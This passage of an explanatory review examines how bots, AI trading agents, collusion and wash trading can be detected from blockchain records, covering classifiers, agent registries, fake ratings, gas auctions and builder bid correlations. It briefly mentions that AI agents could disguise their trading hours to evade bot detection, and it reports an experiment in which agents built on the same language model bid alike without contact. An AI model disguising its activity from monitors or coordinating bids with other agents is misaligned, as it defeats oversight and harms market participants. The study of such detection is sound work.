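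Researchers collected all 270 ordinary addresses that sent transactions in two consecutive blocks in September 2022. Two people independently labelled each address "bot" or "human" after looking at its history, charts and information on the web. They disagreed on 31 addresses, and a third person settled those. The final labels were 137 bots and 133 humans.

The study measures the agreement between the first two people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

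κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned as many of each label as they did, but at random. They agreed on 239 of 270 addresses, so pₒ is 88.5%. The two labels were used about equally often, so pₑ is about 50%. Kappa is then (0.885 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.77, which matches the figure in the paper. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

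A kappa of 0.77 means that the two people who read the evidence largely agreed on the labels. No operator confirmed any label, so both could still have been wrong. For example, if both assumed that nobody trades at four in the morning, they would both have mislabeled a person who does.

The researchers then computed 83 features for each address from its activity over 100,000 blocks, about two weeks. Several of the most informative ones concern time. For one, they counted an address's transactions in each hour of the day and calculated the entropy,

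H = −Σ pₕ log₂ pₕ

where pₕ is the share sent in hour h. An address that is equally active in all 24 hours scores 4.58, and one that spreads its transactions evenly over eight hours scores 3. Another feature, which they call sleepiness, is the longest pause in each two-day period, averaged over all periods. A person who sleeps seven hours a night can't score below about seven hours, while a bot that trades every few minutes scores close to zero. The other leading features were the number of transactions per block, their frequency while the address was active, and the highest price the address had paid for gas.

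Using these features, the best classifiers matched the human labels for 83% of addresses, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 88%. Labeling every address a bot would have matched 51%. One of these classifiers, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), found 77% of the bots, and 87% of the addresses it flagged were bots.

Those results come from a sample in which half the addresses were bots. Bots are probably rarer among addresses in general, because addresses that send something in two particular blocks tend to be very active, as Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge. Judging by the published figures, the random forest wrongly flagged about 12% of the humans. If only one address in ten were a bot and the error rates stayed the same, about 42% of the addresses it flagged would be bots, instead of 87%.

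The researchers also tested whether the features could distinguish kinds of bot, using 111 addresses in each of four groups. Overall accuracy was 77%. Liquidation bots were easy to recognise (93%) because their gas limits are unusually high. Sandwich bots were the hardest (68%), and the classifier misclassified 17% of the addresses with no MEV activity as sandwich bots. The MEV labels came from MEV-Inspect, which missed many arbitrages in Brachmann's comparison, so these percentages partly measure how well the classifier reproduces that tool's labels.

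Later studies have looked more closely at what bots do. But Luo and colleagues and Pahari and colleagues both start from addresses already treated as bots, so their methods don't help with someone who trades by hand.

The clues may be out of date, since the sample comes from the fortnight when Ethereum switched from miners to validators. Many bots now send their trades privately and pay builders directly, so gas prices are probably a weaker clue than they were. A bot that trades three times a day could disguise its timing by trading only during office hours, without missing trades, whereas a sandwich bot that paused for seven hours each night would miss the trades available in those hours. Many AI agents trade slowly enough to disguise their timing this way.

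### What a signature proves

The signer's software calculates a signature from the transaction and the account's private key, and anyone can check it against the address. Producing a valid signature without the key is practically impossible, and changing one digit of the transaction afterwards invalidates the signature. A valid signature therefore proves that a person or program with access to the key approved exactly this transaction.

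The signature contains no information about how the decision came about. In all of the following cases, the transaction on the chain could be identical:

| What chose the trade | How the signature came about |
| --- | --- |
| A person | The person pressed "approve" in a wallet |
| A person, on a language model's advice | The person pressed "approve" in a wallet |
| A program with fixed rules | The program signed automatically |
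| A language model | A program turned the model's output into a transaction and signed it |
| A thief | The thief signed with a stolen copy of the key |

A machine-learning classifier could use timing to separate some of these cases, but not all. A fixed program and a language model can both trade around the clock. If a model's suggestions need a person's approval, trading still stops while that person sleeps.

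One address can also have several users. Ethereum now lets an ordinary account temporarily adopt the code of a smart contract. An owner can use this to give an agent limited authority and withdraw it later, according to *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The person and the agent then act from the same address.

The address that submits a transaction may not be the one that pays. In x402, a system for automatic payments between programs, the payer typically signs an authorisation off-chain, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a public list of 21 facilitators to identify 11.64 million such payments on Base in 30 days, made by 16,892 buyers. An analyst who looked only at the sender of each transaction would wrongly attribute these payments to the facilitators. The token's event log records the real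 payer's address, but not who or what used it.

### AI agents with public addresses

Yu and colleagues ran into this limit in their survey of ten AI investment agent projects. Four of the projects (AIXBT, Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) had published blockchain addresses, so outsiders could follow every transaction from those addresses. But the researchers could not verify for any of the four whether software had executed the trades on its own or a person had signed them. They write that the data reveal "what an agent did, but not who or what initiated the action". Two other projects published dashboards or posts about their trades but no addresses, and the researchers could not trace any activity by the remaining four.

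Eliza runs on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. When a message arrives, the framework adds data such as prices and wallet balances to the language model's prompt, the model selects an action, and a later step updates the agent's memory. An agent can trade only if its developer has installed a trading plugin from a collection of more than 90 plugins. Anyone can read the framework's code, but not a particular agent's settings, so an outsider can't tell from the code whether a given agent can trade or whether its owner signs transactions on its behalf.

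Core contributors to two frameworks told the researchers that real autonomy was rare. The team at Virtuals, a platform on which developers had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, described most of them as basic connections to other services. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. This evidence comes from two conversations about deployments up to late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Verification is still a problem with more capable models, however, because a better trader leaves the same kind of signature.

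Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Both employers benefit if people think well of the sector. The finding on autonomy is unflattering to the projects, so the researchers' affiliations give little reason to doubt it. There is more reason for caution about the paper's interpretation that the problems are signs of an immature market rather than a flawed model. The ten projects were chosen for their size and variety, so "four out of four" isn't an estimate for AI agents in general.

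Yu and colleagues suggest several ways for a project to prove, with off-chain evidence, that its agent acts alone. These include signed logs that connect each decision to a trade, and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which program is running inside them. If the key that signs trades never leaves such an area, outsiders can learn that a particular program signed the trade. They would still need to know the program's inputs, because a program that executes the instruction "buy this token now" is not making the decision.

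Wu's outage comparison produced some evidence about AI from blockchain records without any project's cooperation, but only by pooling data from thousands of bots. Testing a single address this way would require many outages, each at a time when the address would otherwise have traded.

### A registry of agents

Another approach is to have agents register. ERC-8004, one of several proposals for agent identifiers, started on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. It has an identity registry, a reputation registry for ratings, and a planned validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. To register an agent, someone calls a smart contract, which issues a token. The token can link to a file with the agent's name, description and services. Anyone can register, and the contract doesn't check whether the registered agent uses an AI model or is even a program.

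*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, or about 7% across all three chains.

The researchers also sorted the entries into four types. They scored each file on seven yes-or-no items, such as whether it was valid, whether it had a description and whether it declared a service. They separately checked whether the owner had done anything with the entry after setting it up, such as changing the file or replying to a review.

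| Type | Registration file | Later activity by the owner | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Lower half of scores | No | 49.5% |
| Thin but active | Lower half of scores | Yes | 2.6% |
| Inert template | Upper half of scores | No | 47.0% |
| Genuine | Upper half of scores | Yes | 0.9% |

The 0.9%, or roughly 1,600 entries, is easy to misread because the files are divided at the median score. About half of all entries would fall into the lower half however good the files were, so the 49.5% is mostly a product of the method. The share of entries with no link at all, about a quarter across the three blockchains, is a better measure of how many are empty.

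"Inert" describes the upkeep of an agent's registration, so a bot that was registered once and never updated counts as inert even if it trades all day. Xiong and colleagues use upkeep as a proxy for activity because agents work off-chain, where outsiders can't see what they do. An entry can also qualify as genuine without any AI, because none of the items involves evidence that a model exists or makes decisions. The true share of AI agents in the registry could therefore be higher or lower than 0.9%.

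The descriptions don't help much in counting "AI trading agents" because most are copies. About 98,700 entries had a usable description, but these contained only 14,530 different texts, and the 50 most common covered 77% of the entries. On BNB Smart Chain, 91% of the entries with a usable description advertised trading or related financial services, largely because two templates accounted for 85% of them.

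### Entries, wallets and operators

The registry doesn't show how many operators there are, either. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum, which all appeared within 7.7 hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the top ten wallets held 51.4% of the entries. Only 72 entries led to a file that Liu's software could read.

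Such concentration suggests that there are few operators, but a platform may register agents for other people. Xiong and colleagues found an account linked to the platform Nookplot that had received 6,975 agent tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Another project, Olas, held 605 tokens in a shared contract, with each token linked to a separate service. Neither Nookplot nor Olas necessarily operates these agents.

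An even distribution of ownership can be just as misleading. Xiong and colleagues describe ownership on BNB Smart Chain as much less concentrated than on the other two blockchains. Shen and colleagues counted 264,877 registering addresses there up to 1 September 2026, with an average of 1.2 registrations each. They think people were probably creating many wallets in the hope of a future airdrop. If so, ownership looks even because the same people used a new address each time. On Avalanche, by contrast, 54 addresses averaged 33.5 registrations each. Working out the number of operators in either case requires address clustering, with all its weaknesses.

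Researchers don't even agree on the number of entries:

| Source | Date in 2026 | BNB Smart Chain | Base | Ethereum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August | 238,206 | 40,591 | 29,172 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 September | 324,450 | 80,641 | 50,657 |

The August figures for Base and Ethereum are lower than those from May, although the registry kept growing. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public summary of the registry, while Xiong and colleagues counted the contract's own event logs. The summary may have left entries out. Anyone can settle this by recounting the logs.

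An entry also has to be connected to the wallet that acts for it. The registry has a field for the agent's wallet, which at first contains the owner's address. Jin and colleagues sampled 746 entries that advertised tools for language models and traced them to 605 different wallets, using the owner's address if the field was blank. Of these wallets, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between January and August 2026. This suggests far more activity than the 0.9% figure does. But one transaction in seven months was enough for a wallet to count as active, and where the wallet belongs to the owner, the owner may have made the transactions instead of the agent.

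Payments are no better as evidence of agents at work. Shen and colleagues examined 432,913 x402 payments made through one contract on Base. They totaled $130,171, of which $103,687 moved on a single day, 4 December 2025. Part of that day's total came from one payment of $9,997, which recipients repeatedly split in half and passed on. At least 42% of the day's volume was the same money counted again. The median payment overall was about a tenth of a cent. Given the number and size of the tiny payments, programs probably made most of them, but those programs could have been simple scripts rather than AI agents.

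### Ratings from unknown raters

The reputation registry could in principle provide feedback from customers who have dealt with an agent, which the identity registry lacks. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% to 100% of the ratings, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of the raters sent no payments of the type x402 uses during the period studied.

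The contract prevents owners from rating their own agents, but its check can only compare addresses, so an owner can leave a high rating from a second address for a median fee of $0.0027 on Base. The contract also doesn't limit scores to a sensible range. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9 out of 100. One further rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues grouped raters by the address that first funded them to estimate how many were the same people. This flagged 73.5% of the raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none. The rule excludes smart contracts as funders. If it doesn't also exclude the ordinary addresses that exchanges use for withdrawals, some of the flagged raters are unrelated and the percentages are too high.

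In one of their cases, the evidence goes beyond a shared funder. A single operator on Base funded 80 wallets through one contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. In 56 of them, the sequence was the same down to the transaction numbers, with eight transactions, then ten consecutive ratings, then no further activity. Eighty independent customers would hardly behave like that, so a program almost certainly sent the ratings, and one operator almost certainly ran it. Nobody can tell from the record whether an AI model was involved.

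## Collusion: telling coordination from similar behaviour

Collusion requires at least two parties who could compete but hold back so that each gains, so eighty wallets that belong to one operator can't collude. An outsider who sees several addresses behaving alike has to find out how many operators control them, and then whether those operators are coordinating or only reacting to the same events.

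In an explicit agreement, competitors discuss and agree on a plan, such as who will bid for which trades. In tacit coordination, they never discuss a plan, but each competes less aggressively because it expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. Under common ownership, one person or firm controls several apparent competitors. Under vertical integration, one firm controls successive stages of a business, as when a block builder runs its own searcher.

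The law treats these arrangements differently. Cartel rules in the United States and the European Union target agreements and similar contacts between competitors. Tacit coordination is generally lawful on its own. Owning several bidders or a supplier is a common business practice, although regulators may object to particular mergers.

| Arrangement | What may appear in blocks or bidding data | What would confirm it |
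| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit agreement | Rivals stop contesting each other's trades, or pay each other | Messages, contracts, testimony |
| Tacit coordination | Small raises, and retaliation after a large one | Evidence that each bidder's restraint depends on the others' |
| Common ownership | Shared funding, code or timing | Company records, or one key that controls all the bidders |
| Vertical integration | A searcher whose trades appear in one builder's blocks | Company records |

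An analyst can sometimes tell from the log alone that several bots have the same owner, for example when a single key controls the contract that directs them all. An explicit agreement and tacit coordination can produce exactly the same bids. They differ only in whether the parties talked, and the log would not record that conversation because it would have happened off-chain.

### From similar bids to collusion

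Suppose that two bidders raise and lower their bids together. The argument that they collude has four premises:

1. Their bids move together more than chance would produce.
2. Different operators control them.
3. No outside influence on both bidders, such as the price of ETH on Binance, explains the similarity.
4. Each holds back because of how it expects the other to respond, and not because holding back would pay anyway.
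5. Therefore they collude.

Statistics can show that bids move together. Showing that the bidders have different operators takes address clustering or company records. Ruling out outside influences requires a list of everything both bidders respond to, much of which is off-chain. The bidders' reasons for restraint are the hardest to establish, because they depend on what each would have done if the other had behaved differently. Even if all four premises hold, an analyst can't tell whether the bidders made an agreement.

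### Bots that outbid each other in public

The first detailed evidence comes from the years when miners ordered transactions. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest gas price first. A bot that saw a rival going after the same arbitrage could replace its own transaction by resending it with the same nonce and a higher gas price. The rival could then do the same. Daian and colleagues called this contest a priority gas auction.

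Two bots bid against each other for the Free Coin trade of November 2018, opening at about 25 gwei per unit of gas and sending 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The miner's block included both bots' transactions, and one bot's bid of 134.02 gwei, made after 4.9 seconds, beat the other's 133.76 gwei. The losing transaction failed but still cost its sender about $1.50 in gas. Both bots kept bidding for several seconds after the winning bid. One of the last bids, at 7,716 gwei, would have cost 0.87 ETH in fees to earn 0.79 ETH. If the block had come later, the miner would have taken the whole profit, so both bots had a reason to bid less aggressively.

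Daian and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between two bots. Neither knows when the next block will arrive, bids can only go up, and the loser pays part of its last bid. The most common Ethereum software at the time relayed a replacement bid only if its price was at least 12.5% higher than the bot's previous one.

In the model's cooperative strategy, the bots take turns bidding at regular intervals, and each makes the smallest possible raise. Which bot wins depends on when the block arrives. If one bot bids too early or raises too far, the other immediately bids so high that nobody can profit, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The bots don't need to communicate, as long as each recognises the pattern.

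The pattern lasts only if a bot can't earn more by breaking it. Daian and colleagues estimated that the bots bid about 0.4 seconds apart and saw each other's bids after about 0.1 seconds. At those speeds, a bot can expect to earn more by waiting for its turn than by jumping ahead, throughout the 17 or so rounds before fees would use up the prize. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither bot can gain by changing only its own strategy. If bots bid every two seconds but took three seconds to see a rival's bid, cheating would pay, because the punishment would often come too late.

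In the recorded auctions, the bots' typical raises converged over time on 12.5% and 15%. Daian and colleagues interpret this as movement towards cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots cooperated perfectly. The evidence is weak, because 12.5% was also the smallest raise the software allowed, and a bot programmed only to outbid its rival by the smallest possible raise would often have made the same bids. Over the same period, the bots also raised more often per auction and responded faster, whereas cooperating bots would gain from making fewer bids. Retaliation would be better evidence of cooperation. If bots regularly answered an unusually large raise with a ruinous one, their restraint at other times would seem to depend on their rivals' restraint.

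Most arbitrage opportunities attracted only one bidder. The operators might have divided the opportunities among themselves off-chain, or the other bots might not have noticed them. A perfectly successful agreement would leave no bidding contest to study, and Daian and colleagues point out that there isn't enough data on the chain to tell the two explanations apart.

### Public bids as a help to colluders

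In this model, cooperation depends on each bot seeing the other's bids quickly. Daian and colleagues compare this auction with a sealed one, in which each bot makes a single hidden bid. Each bot would then bid almost the full value of the trade and keep almost nothing, because it could not detect and punish a rival's higher bid in time.

Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He made a more general version of this argument in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019). Members of a cartel often can't tell whether their sales fell because a partner secretly cut prices or because customers bought less. A shared ledger that reveals activity across the market helps them tell the difference, which makes cheating easier to punish and the cartel easier to sustain. Cong and He also argue that smart contracts can help new firms enter a market, so blockchains can either strengthen or weaken competition.

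Hiding the bids doesn't guarantee competition, however. Arbitrum, a rollup, sells a 200-millisecond head start over other traders, one minute at a time, in a sealed-bid auction called Timeboost. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) analyses 494,608 of these auctions up to April 2026. Three firms won 99.74% of them: Selini Capital and Wintermute, which trade for themselves, and Kairos, which resells its access to other traders.

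In mid-February 2026, transactions to contracts that had depended on Selini's or Wintermute's access began to arrive through Kairos. Kairos won about 91% of the auctions from then on. The average price of a minute fell from roughly $10 to $30 before the change to $5.65 after it.

A simplified example shows why the price would fall. Suppose one trader would pay 30 dollars for a minute of access, a second 25 and a third 5. If all three bid, the first wins and pays 25 dollars. If the first two buy their access through a reseller instead, the reseller can win and pay 5. Arbitrum then receives 20 dollars less, whether or not the two traders discussed their bids.

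Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost allows collusion. But the traders also had an innocent reason to share the head start sold at auction. On average, the winner used it in only 10.72% of the minute's blocks, and Kairos charges by the transaction instead of by the minute. Traders of this kind pay Kairos off-chain, so outsiders can't see the terms. The contracts might show whether Selini and Wintermute had promised to stop bidding against each other or had each found a cheaper way to buy.

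### Exclusive ties between searchers and builders

Searchers could also coordinate with whoever orders the transactions. In 2019 Daian and colleagues found no sign of this, because the bots' transactions were spread evenly across the groups of miners. Searchers have since formed much closer ties with builders.

*Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.19 million blocks from October 2023 to March 2024. Three builders (beaverbuild, rsync and Titan) produced about 80% of them. Builders tended to be more profitable if they received transactions from exclusive providers, either searchers they owned or outside firms with exclusive deals. The profit figures exclude any off-chain refunds to searchers.

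To identify exclusive ties, an analyst has to allow for the size of the builders. A builder that produces half of all blocks will include about half of most searchers' trades without any special arrangement. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared where each stream of transactions paid its fees with the builders' shares of the whole market, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

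D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the stream's payments that goes to builder i, and qᵢ is that builder's share of the market. Suppose three builders have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. A stream that divides its payments in the same proportions scores 0, one that pays only the largest builder scores 1, and one that pays only the smallest scores 2.32. Zhang and colleagues then weighted the score by the total amount paid, so that a stream with a handful of transactions couldn't rank highly by chance.

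Between September 2023 and August 2025, 75 streams were scored as exclusive, and they supplied 70.53% of builders' trading-related revenue. Because of the score's weighting, a very large stream needs less skew towards one builder to score highly, so some of the 75 may have gone to more than one builder. The score also can't distinguish a searcher that the builder owns from an independent one with a contract, or from one that prefers the builder because that builder wins often.

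These ties are between firms at different stages of production, so they aren't agreements between competitors. They can still weaken competition, because other builders lose the transactions they need to make a strong bid.

BuilderNet, by contrast, is cooperation that competing builders publicly announced, so nobody needs to infer it from their bids. Flashbots, beaverbuild and Nethermind launched it to share transactions inside trusted execution environments. Their stated aim was to make the market less concentrated. It produced 25.5% of blocks by January 2026. Zhang and colleagues object that its members no longer have to bid against each other. The disagreement is about whether sharing transactions helps small builders more than the loss of rival bids costs validators.

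### Low bids and high profits without an agreement

A few builders that bid low and still win almost every auction look like a cartel. In *Private Order Flows and Builder Bidding Dynamics* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the top three builders bid 26.87% lower than the others, yet together they won more than 95% of the time.

The paper attributes this to unequal access to private transactions, which made up only 12% of transactions but supplied 54.59% of block rewards. Suppose one builder's transactions are worth 0.10 ETH and its best rival's are worth 0.06 ETH. The rival can't bid more than 0.06 ETH without losing money. Even if it bids that much, the first builder's best choice is to bid slightly more, win, and keep almost 40% of the value of its transactions.

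The advantage tends to grow because searchers prefer a builder likely to win. As the builder rsync expanded in early 2023, the number of private bundles it received rose from almost none to more than 15,000 by May. That number fell when rsync later lost market share.

Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2024), in *From Competition to Centralization*, tested the explanation with simulated auctions between ten builders. Each builder bid the full value of its public transactions plus a low, middle or high fraction of the value of its private ones. The researchers ran 1,000 auctions for each combination of strategies, then used an algorithm that imitates evolution to find which strategies would last.

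When all ten builders had equal speed and similar access to private transactions, they all bid high. They would have kept more money if they had all bid low, since each would still have won a tenth of the auctions. But any builder could win far more often by raising its bid, so low bidding didn't last. A speed advantage of up to 200 milliseconds changed these incentives very little, while access to private transactions changed them much more. Five builders had a 30% chance of receiving each private order, and the other five had a 40% to 100% chance. As the gap widened, the group with better access won most of the auctions while bidding a smaller share of its blocks' value.

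Wu and colleagues conclude that builders "do not collude, but instead compete to create an oligopoly". The simulation shows that a market can become concentrated and profitable without collusion. It is weaker evidence about real builders, because each simulated auction is independent, so no builder can punish a rival in the next one. Real builders can bid against each other every 12 seconds, or 7,200 times a day, and such frequent contact between a few firms favours tacit coordination. In an earlier model, which gave simulated builders a narrower choice of strategies, they colluded mildly.

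### Communities in the payment network

Another approach is to look for groups that repeatedly deal with each other. In *The Impact of Maximal Extractable Value*, Mancino (2025) built a network of Ethereum addresses from January 2024, linked by their transactions and payments. An algorithm then divided the addresses into communities with many internal links and few links to each other.

Modularity measures how well such a division fits. It is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share expected if the same addresses formed the same number of links at random. With two communities of equal size, about half of the links would fall inside a community by chance. If 90% do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The main network of private transactions, with 255,347 addresses, had a modularity of 0.81.

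Many of these links are payments that winning builders owe to validators. They don't reflect a choice of partner, so they aren't strong evidence of organised groups. Mancino therefore compared a network without these payments with one that used them to link builders and validators.

| Addresses in the network | Without required payments | Based on required payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searchers, builders and validators | 0.32 | 0.33 |
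| The same, plus ordinary wallets | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus senders of private transactions | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The network of voluntary dealings has lower modularity in every row, though it should have higher modularity if modularity measured collusion. Mancino therefore warns against inferring collusion from high modularity, but still treats the clusters of voluntary dealings as signs of stable relationships. Such relationships are common in any supply chain, and a searcher that always uses the same builder may just be satisfied with the service.

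Some of the thesis's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that most links in both kinds of network run between communities, and that usually less than 30% of links are inside communities when the network is based on required payments. But modularity can't be higher than the share of links inside communities, so a score of 0.82 requires that share to be at least 82%. The two calculations must have used different links or weights.

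### Builders whose bids move together

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether collusion can be inferred from similar bids. Relays publish builders' losing bids as well as their winning ones, so the researchers could compare all the bidders. They collected 77,684 bids by 39 builders from 5,408 auctions over 24 days.

Builders bid more for a valuable block, so raw bids would rise and fall together even in a perfectly competitive market. Xu and colleagues first predicted each bid from the general level of bidding in that auction, the builder's usual level and the builder's response to public conditions, then subtracted the prediction from the actual bid to get a residual. Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained. For each pair of builders, they calculated the correlation of the residuals, which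 is 0 if the residuals are unrelated and +1 if they move together perfectly.

A regulator could screen for collusion by investigating every pair of builders whose correlation is above some threshold. Two unrelated builders will show some correlation by chance, but this falls by about half when the number of auctions quadruples. If chance were the only problem, the regulator could lower the threshold by collecting more data.

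Innocent pairs can also be correlated for lasting reasons. For a screen to flag only a share α of innocent pairs, the threshold has to be

τ = F⁻¹(1 − α)

where F is the distribution of correlations among innocent pairs. If α is 5%, τ is the value that 95% of innocent pairs stay below. The number of auctions doesn't appear in the formula, so more data gives a more precise estimate of the threshold but doesn't lower it.

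Xu and colleagues checked this with the 55 pairs that had at least 3,000 auctions in common. They calculated the correlations from samples of different sizes, then shuffled the bids to see how much correlation chance alone would produce.

| Auctions used for each pair | 95th percentile after shuffling | 95th percentile in the real bids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | +0.153 | +0.910 |
| 300 | +0.085 | +0.902 |
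| 1,000 | +0.050 | +0.898 |
| 3,000 | +0.028 | +0.893 |

With thirty times as much data, the chance correlation almost disappeared, while the real one barely changed.

Many of the correlated pairs belonged to one operator that bid under several names, which is lawful and common. After the researchers removed the pairs they could identify as sharing an operator, a screen with 5% false alarms still needed a threshold of +0.81. Also removing pairs that bid at the same moments lowered the threshold to +0.50, but this step assumes that pairs with shared timing also share equipment. If some of those pairs were real competitors, +0.50 is too low. Both thresholds are at least 20 times what would be needed if correlations arose only by chance.

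Even this calculation depends on assuming that the remaining pairs were innocent. Nobody has ground truth about builders' private dealings, and Xu and colleagues describe the group as lawful or unattributed. If some of those builders did collude, their correlations helped set the threshold, and a screen based on it would miss others who behaved the same way.

The five most suspicious pairs of bidders in the data had correlations of up to +0.992 and almost never overtook each other for the highest bid. The explanation was ordinary, since one operator controlled both identities in each pair. A regulator using the screen would have investigated these pairs first. Xu and colleagues also prove that some coordination leaves no trace in any single bidder's prices or bids, so auditing bidders one at a time can miss it, however much data the auditor has.

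### Counting operators

Because lawful common ownership and a conspiracy can look the same in the bids, Xu and colleagues recommend estimating how many independent decision-makers the market contains. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index,

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each bidder's share of the market, here its share of the leading bids. The index is 1 if a single bidder always leads and 1/n if n bidders lead equally often. Its inverse therefore gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration.

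| How the researchers grouped the bidders | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.0655 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.2277 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.2782 | 3.6 |

Validators appear to have the equivalent of about fifteen equally strong bidders to choose from when each name is counted separately, but about four when names are grouped by operator. They have fewer independent offers whether the operator registered several names for convenience or to make the market look competitive. A regulator can therefore learn that competition is weak without proving why two bidders behave alike.

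Analysts can also check this method better than a test for collusion, because they have independent labels for some operators but none for collusion. A random pair with the same labelled operator has a higher bid correlation than another random pair about 95% of the time. But this estimate comes from only 24 same-operator pairs, from six operators, and its uncertainty range is 75% to 99%.

The concentration figures come from a single day. The labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders in the sample used to test them, and one of the two label sources could identify a builder only from a block it had won. Each unlabelled builder counts as a separate operator, so the true number of operators may be below 23. A longer dataset didn't help, because it included few winning blocks and the labels covered only 9 of its 39 builders.

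Grouping by behaviour can fill some of these gaps, but it again treats similarity as proof. At one setting, the method split five identities of one operator and merged two differently labelled operators that together held 17.5% of the leading bids. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using behaviour together with labels.

### Two copies of one language model

Competing firms may also behave alike because they use the same AI model. Block builders don't run language models, so Xu and colleagues tested this in a separate laboratory experiment. They created 60 agents by giving each of 20 models, from 19 developers, three different sets of instructions. The agents bid on the same series of invented orders without communicating, for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

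The researchers again removed what public information could explain, this time the six features of each order that the agents could see, such as its size and urgency. In the strictest version of the analysis, at a temperature of 0.3, pairs of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of +0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with +0.0001 for pairs built on different models. Two firms that bought the same model could therefore make slightly similar bids without any contact, even if they gave it different instructions.

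The effect is small and uneven. In the strict analysis, it was distinguishable from zero at only one of the five temperatures, and the average for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to +0.17. The correlation tended to fall as the temperature rose. Many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result may not hold for the models that firms use now. A correlation of +0.053 is only about a tenth of the lowest threshold that Xu and colleagues calculated for builders, so a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would not detect language-model agents with this much in common if they were bidding in that market.

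## Deception: true records that mislead

Suppose one person controls two addresses and sells a token back and forth between them a hundred times. The ledger correctly records a hundred trades, but a buyer who takes them as a sign that many people want the token will be wrong.

Deception is conduct meant to produce a false belief. Concealment, by contrast, only keeps people from learning something, as when a searcher sends trades privately, and in error nobody intends the false belief, as when an analyst mistakes two strangers using the same router for one attacker. Some deception happens off-chain. For example, a project may advertise an account as an autonomous agent when a person runs it by hand. Deception is harder for a monitor to deal with when the misleading evidence is the ledger itself.

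Trading bots also read the ledger, and they act on prices and profits that they calculate from public data. They have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so "deceiving a bot" here means that an attacker arranges those data so that the bot's calculation leads to a loss. When the attacker also uses a conventional bot, the intention to deceive belongs to that bot's operator, so evidence of it has to come from what the operator said, wrote or built.

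### Wash trading in closed loops

Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to create a false impression of activity. People do it to draw attention to a token, to climb rankings sorted by volume, or to qualify for rewards for past trading. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) starts from guidance by CME Group, an American exchange company, under which wash trading requires both intent and a "wash result". The traders must intend the trades to be fictitious, and accounts under common ownership must buy and sell the same thing at about the same price. The ledger contains the amounts and prices, but not the owners or their intentions.

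Victor and Weintraud looked for wash trades in about 8.9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early DEXs. These exchanges matched buyers with sellers instead of using pools, so every trade had an address on each side. The method treats each trade as an arrow from seller to buyer. It finds groups of accounts in which tokens can travel from any member to any other, and keeps the groups that turn up at least 100 times. It then adds up what each account in a group bought and sold within an hour, a day or a week. If every account's position has changed by no more than 1% of the average trade size, the method labels the trades as wash trades. Otherwise it drops the last trade and repeats the check.

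For example, suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells 100 to C, and C sells 100 to A. The three trades add 300 tokens to the recorded volume, but each account ends with as many tokens as it started with. If A then sells 40 more tokens to B, the sums no longer balance until the program drops that last trade. If the 40-token sale had come first, dropping trades from the end would never restore the balance, and the program would miss the loop in that window.

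The method found wash trades worth 159 million dollars, affecting 31.5% of the tokens on IDEX and 42.1% of those on EtherDelta. The most reliable part is the 77 million dollars in trades where the buyer and seller were the same address. The rest depends on an inference about ownership. Victor and Weintraud call their total a lower bound because they chose strict settings. They acknowledge that looser settings could wrongly flag short-term speculators who sell and soon buy back from the same partner by chance. Strict settings make this mistake less likely, but its frequency is unknown because nobody knew the real owners.

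### A network method for Polymarket

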